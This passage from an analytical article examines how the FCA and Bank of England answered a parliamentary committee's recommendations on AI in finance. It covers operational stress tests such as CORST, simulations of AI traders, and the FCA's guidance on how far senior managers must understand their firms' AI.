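The FCA's rules make someone at each firm responsible for the outcome, whatever technology the firm uses. David Geale told the committee that the FCA had already punished a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm. This approach works well when one firm harms its own customers, because the regulator can see that a lender is treating people badly without reading the code, and the lender cannot blame the program.

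Geale did not think his supervisors could spot a rogue piece of data in a model. They would instead look at results, including customer complaints and sales trends. He knew of no case of the FCA telling a firm that its management of AI was inadequate. He thought firms were adopting AI cautiously because the rules made individuals accountable.

Complaints can take weeks to arrive. That may be soon enough to deal with an unfair insurance policy, but it is too late for a market crash, which can happen in an afternoon. Holding senior managers accountable also has little effect on herding, because a market can crash even if all of them have behaved properly.

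The Bank has come close to conceding this. In its July 2026 report, it wrote that a "key policy question" was whether regulators had the information and powers to monitor and contain the collective behaviour of AI systems in markets. If that question is still open, monitoring cannot yet replace a test.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

At the same hearing, Hillier asked the regulators whether they were "waiting for something to go wrong before you act". A few minutes later, Mutton said that their approach had to include "dealing with the impact of situations when they occur", which on its own sounds like he was agreeing.

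Mutton's full answer was more sensible. He said regulators could not put all their effort into preventing and detecting errors, because some would always get through. They had to balance that work against limiting the damage and helping firms recover. The Bank already deals with cyber-attacks and computer failures this way, and few specialists would disagree with the approach.

Mutton's answer is a good defence against a charge of negligence, but it supports the committee's case for testing. A regulator that expects some failures needs to know whether firms can recover from them, and it can find out only from a rehearsal or a real failure.

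Hall offered a different defence, that it was too early to recommend new powers because the FPC did not think the AI already in use posed a systemic risk. That assessment may well have been correct in October 2025, but the committee's complaint was that the authorities would be unprepared if the risk grew.

Whether the regulators can safely wait depends on how long a test takes. The Bank's first system-wide exercise took about 17 months from launch to final report. The second should take up to 18 months, and the current operational stress test about 15. The danger can grow in less time than that, as it did when AI's cyber abilities improved between October 2025 and May 2026. If the Bank had started planning a test only in May, it would have had no findings until the second half of 2027.

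Hall's side also has a good argument. If the Bank had written a cyber scenario in October 2025 based on what most experts then believed, it might have assumed attackers much slower than those of 2026. Capital, spare cash and working backups protect a bank whatever the cause of trouble, so a regulator can prepare for AI without knowing what AI will do. Hall told MPs that UK households, companies and banks were already fairly resilient.

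That argument is strongest for loan losses, where the UK has tested its banks severely. It is weaker for the risks in which AI changes how many firms get into trouble at once and how fast, because a reserve that is ample when one bank is in trouble may not be enough when five are. The uncertainty is a reason to keep early tests small and revise the scenario often, rather than to have no test at all.

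"Wait and see" is therefore an unfair description of the Bank's effort, because the Bank had watched AI more closely and for longer than the phrase suggests. But it was accurate about stress testing when the committee used it. Breeden wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified", but did not say what would justify acting. The Bank could have answered the committee more convincingly by naming a threshold. For example, it could have promised a market test once AI models were making a tenth of all gilt trades without human approval, or an outage test once five large banks relied on the same model to process payments.

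### Tests under way and planned

Breeden's letter described three strands of work in response to the recommendation: scenario analysis by the Bank, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of AI traders. By early December 2026 the work had reached the following stages.

| Work | Stage | Who takes part | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Under way | Bank staff | Main cause of the shock |
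| 2026 operational stress test | Began in April; findings due in summer 2027 | Systemic firms that volunteer | None stated; a cloud provider and other suppliers fail |
| Exercise on simultaneous cyber incidents | Planned for December 2026 | Financial authorities | Frontier AI features in the incidents |
| 2027 operational stress test | Planned | Systemic firms that volunteer | Frontier AI features in the scenario |
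| Simulation of AI traders (Project Logos) | Under way | Researchers | Language models manage portfolios |
| Next system-wide exercise | No decision | Not yet chosen | One of several possible subjects |

Bank staff are using scenario analysis to work out how different paths for AI could affect the economy and the main financial markets. Breeden said this would help ensure that the Bank's stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. The work could improve later tests, but it does not directly prepare firms because they take no part in it.

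The Bank of England has renamed its cyber stress test the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, or CORST. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the test can now cover more than payments and settlement, and companies the Bank doesn't supervise can join as observers and advisers. The 2026 scenario is a failure at a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank has aligned it with the industry simulation SIMEX26, which is probably the cloud rehearsal that banks and authorities held in October.

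This fits the test Hall described to MPs in October 2025 much better than the 2024 test does. The FPC had approved the aims of the new tests three months before he spoke, so he may have had those tests in mind.

The 2026 test addresses one of the committee's three risks, dependence on a few suppliers. The Bank has not published the details that would determine whether the test is also AI-specific. It could show what happens when a bank loses fraud checks that run on an AI model in the failed cloud, but participants will learn very little about AI if they consider only their databases and websites.

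The December exercise that Business Quarter reports is useful preparation, since a bank under attack may need decisions from the Bank of England, the FCA and HM Treasury within hours. But it tests the officials who oversee firms, and the committee wanted the firms themselves to be better prepared.

The 2027 operational test comes closest to what the committee asked for. It will be the Bank's first operational test to include frontier AI in its scenario, and will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services. The Bank wrote in July that this kind of work would probably have to give more weight to incidents at many firms at once and to failures that spread through shared technology.

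The Bank could still satisfy the recommendation in name only, by taking an ordinary cyber-attack and calling the attackers' tools AI. A simple check is whether removing the AI would change the scenario. An attack on one bank over several weeks would look the same without AI, but one that exploits a newly discovered flaw at five banks within two days, before the supplier has a patch ready, depends partly on AI.

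Participation in the test is also voluntary, and the Bank invites systemic firms in rotation, so a firm with a serious weakness may not take part in a given year. If the 2027 test follows the same timetable as the 2026 one, its findings will appear in the summer of 2028, about two and a half years after the committee's report. Participants will learn from the workshops sooner, but other firms will have to wait for the published findings.

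There has been much less progress on tests of trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's testing would focus on herding. Breeden was describing the research on simulated traders, though the headline could suggest that the Bank had begun stress-testing firms. The Bank's staff are also studying the use of AI agents in trading and payments in more depth.

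The next system-wide exercise could become the market test that Hall suggested to MPs. In October 2026, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said that turmoil caused by AI was among the options. A second person said the Bank had not decided, and a third said it had options other than AI. The current exercise on private markets ends in the first half of 2027. If an AI exercise started immediately afterwards and took as long, the results would arrive around the end of 2028.

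The committee made the recommendation to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". On a strict reading, it requires a test of such shocks, and neither regulator has met it or committed to a test that would. On a looser reading, any stress test with AI in the scenario is enough. The Bank has promised one for 2027, and the FCA has promised none. The committee set no deadline, so the Bank is not late on either reading.

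The Bank has a reasonable case for starting with services, because few firms let AI trade by itself and the cyber threat grew quickly during 2026. According to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*, Breeden told a conference in June that her "most proximate" concerns about AI and financial stability came from the change in what AI agents could do. The Bank of England's later *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the committee's chair, is also about cyber risk and cites the FPC's July reports.

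It is uncertain how much of this the committee caused. The FPC already had such tests on its list of options. But Breeden committed to putting AI into cyber tests about a week before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so her commitment was not just a reaction to the model. The Bank cited her reply to the committee when it described the same work in July. The MPs at least obtained a written commitment that they can ask about at later hearings.

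### The guidance for firms

The recommendation on guidance is easier to check, because it set a deadline and specified what the FCA should explain, including how well senior managers must understand their firms' AI. The regulators' evidence shows why a manager might want that explained. Geale told MPs that "I did not understand it" was no defence. Mutton said that nobody would have perfect understanding all the time, and that having it would probably not be a good outcome. Hall came closest to a rule, saying that understanding has to be "almost full" where the risk is material, and that much less will do where the risk is small. A manager who must sign off an AI system for mortgage decisions would still have to guess what "almost full" means and how to prove it.

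In its April reply, the FCA pointed to the Mills Review, which it had launched in January to study how AI will affect retail financial services into the 2030s and beyond. The review can help the FCA decide whether its rules will need to change, but firms still need guidance on what the current rules require of the systems they already use.

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice in firms' use of AI. These are closer to the request and to what the industry had wanted. When the regulators consulted on AI in 2022, respondents said that live guidance or best practice could help because the technology was changing so fast. Examples are quick to update, and they show a firm what a sensible arrangement looks like.

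Examples are less useful for showing the minimum that the rules require. If the FCA praises a bank for having a committee of specialists review every model, a small lender still does not know whether it would break the rules by having one person do it. Examples therefore only partly meet the recommendation unless they also state what a senior manager has to know. The FCA has until 31 December to add that. Its draft guidance on cyber resilience will not provide it, since it covers a different subject and the consultation runs until 26 February 2027.
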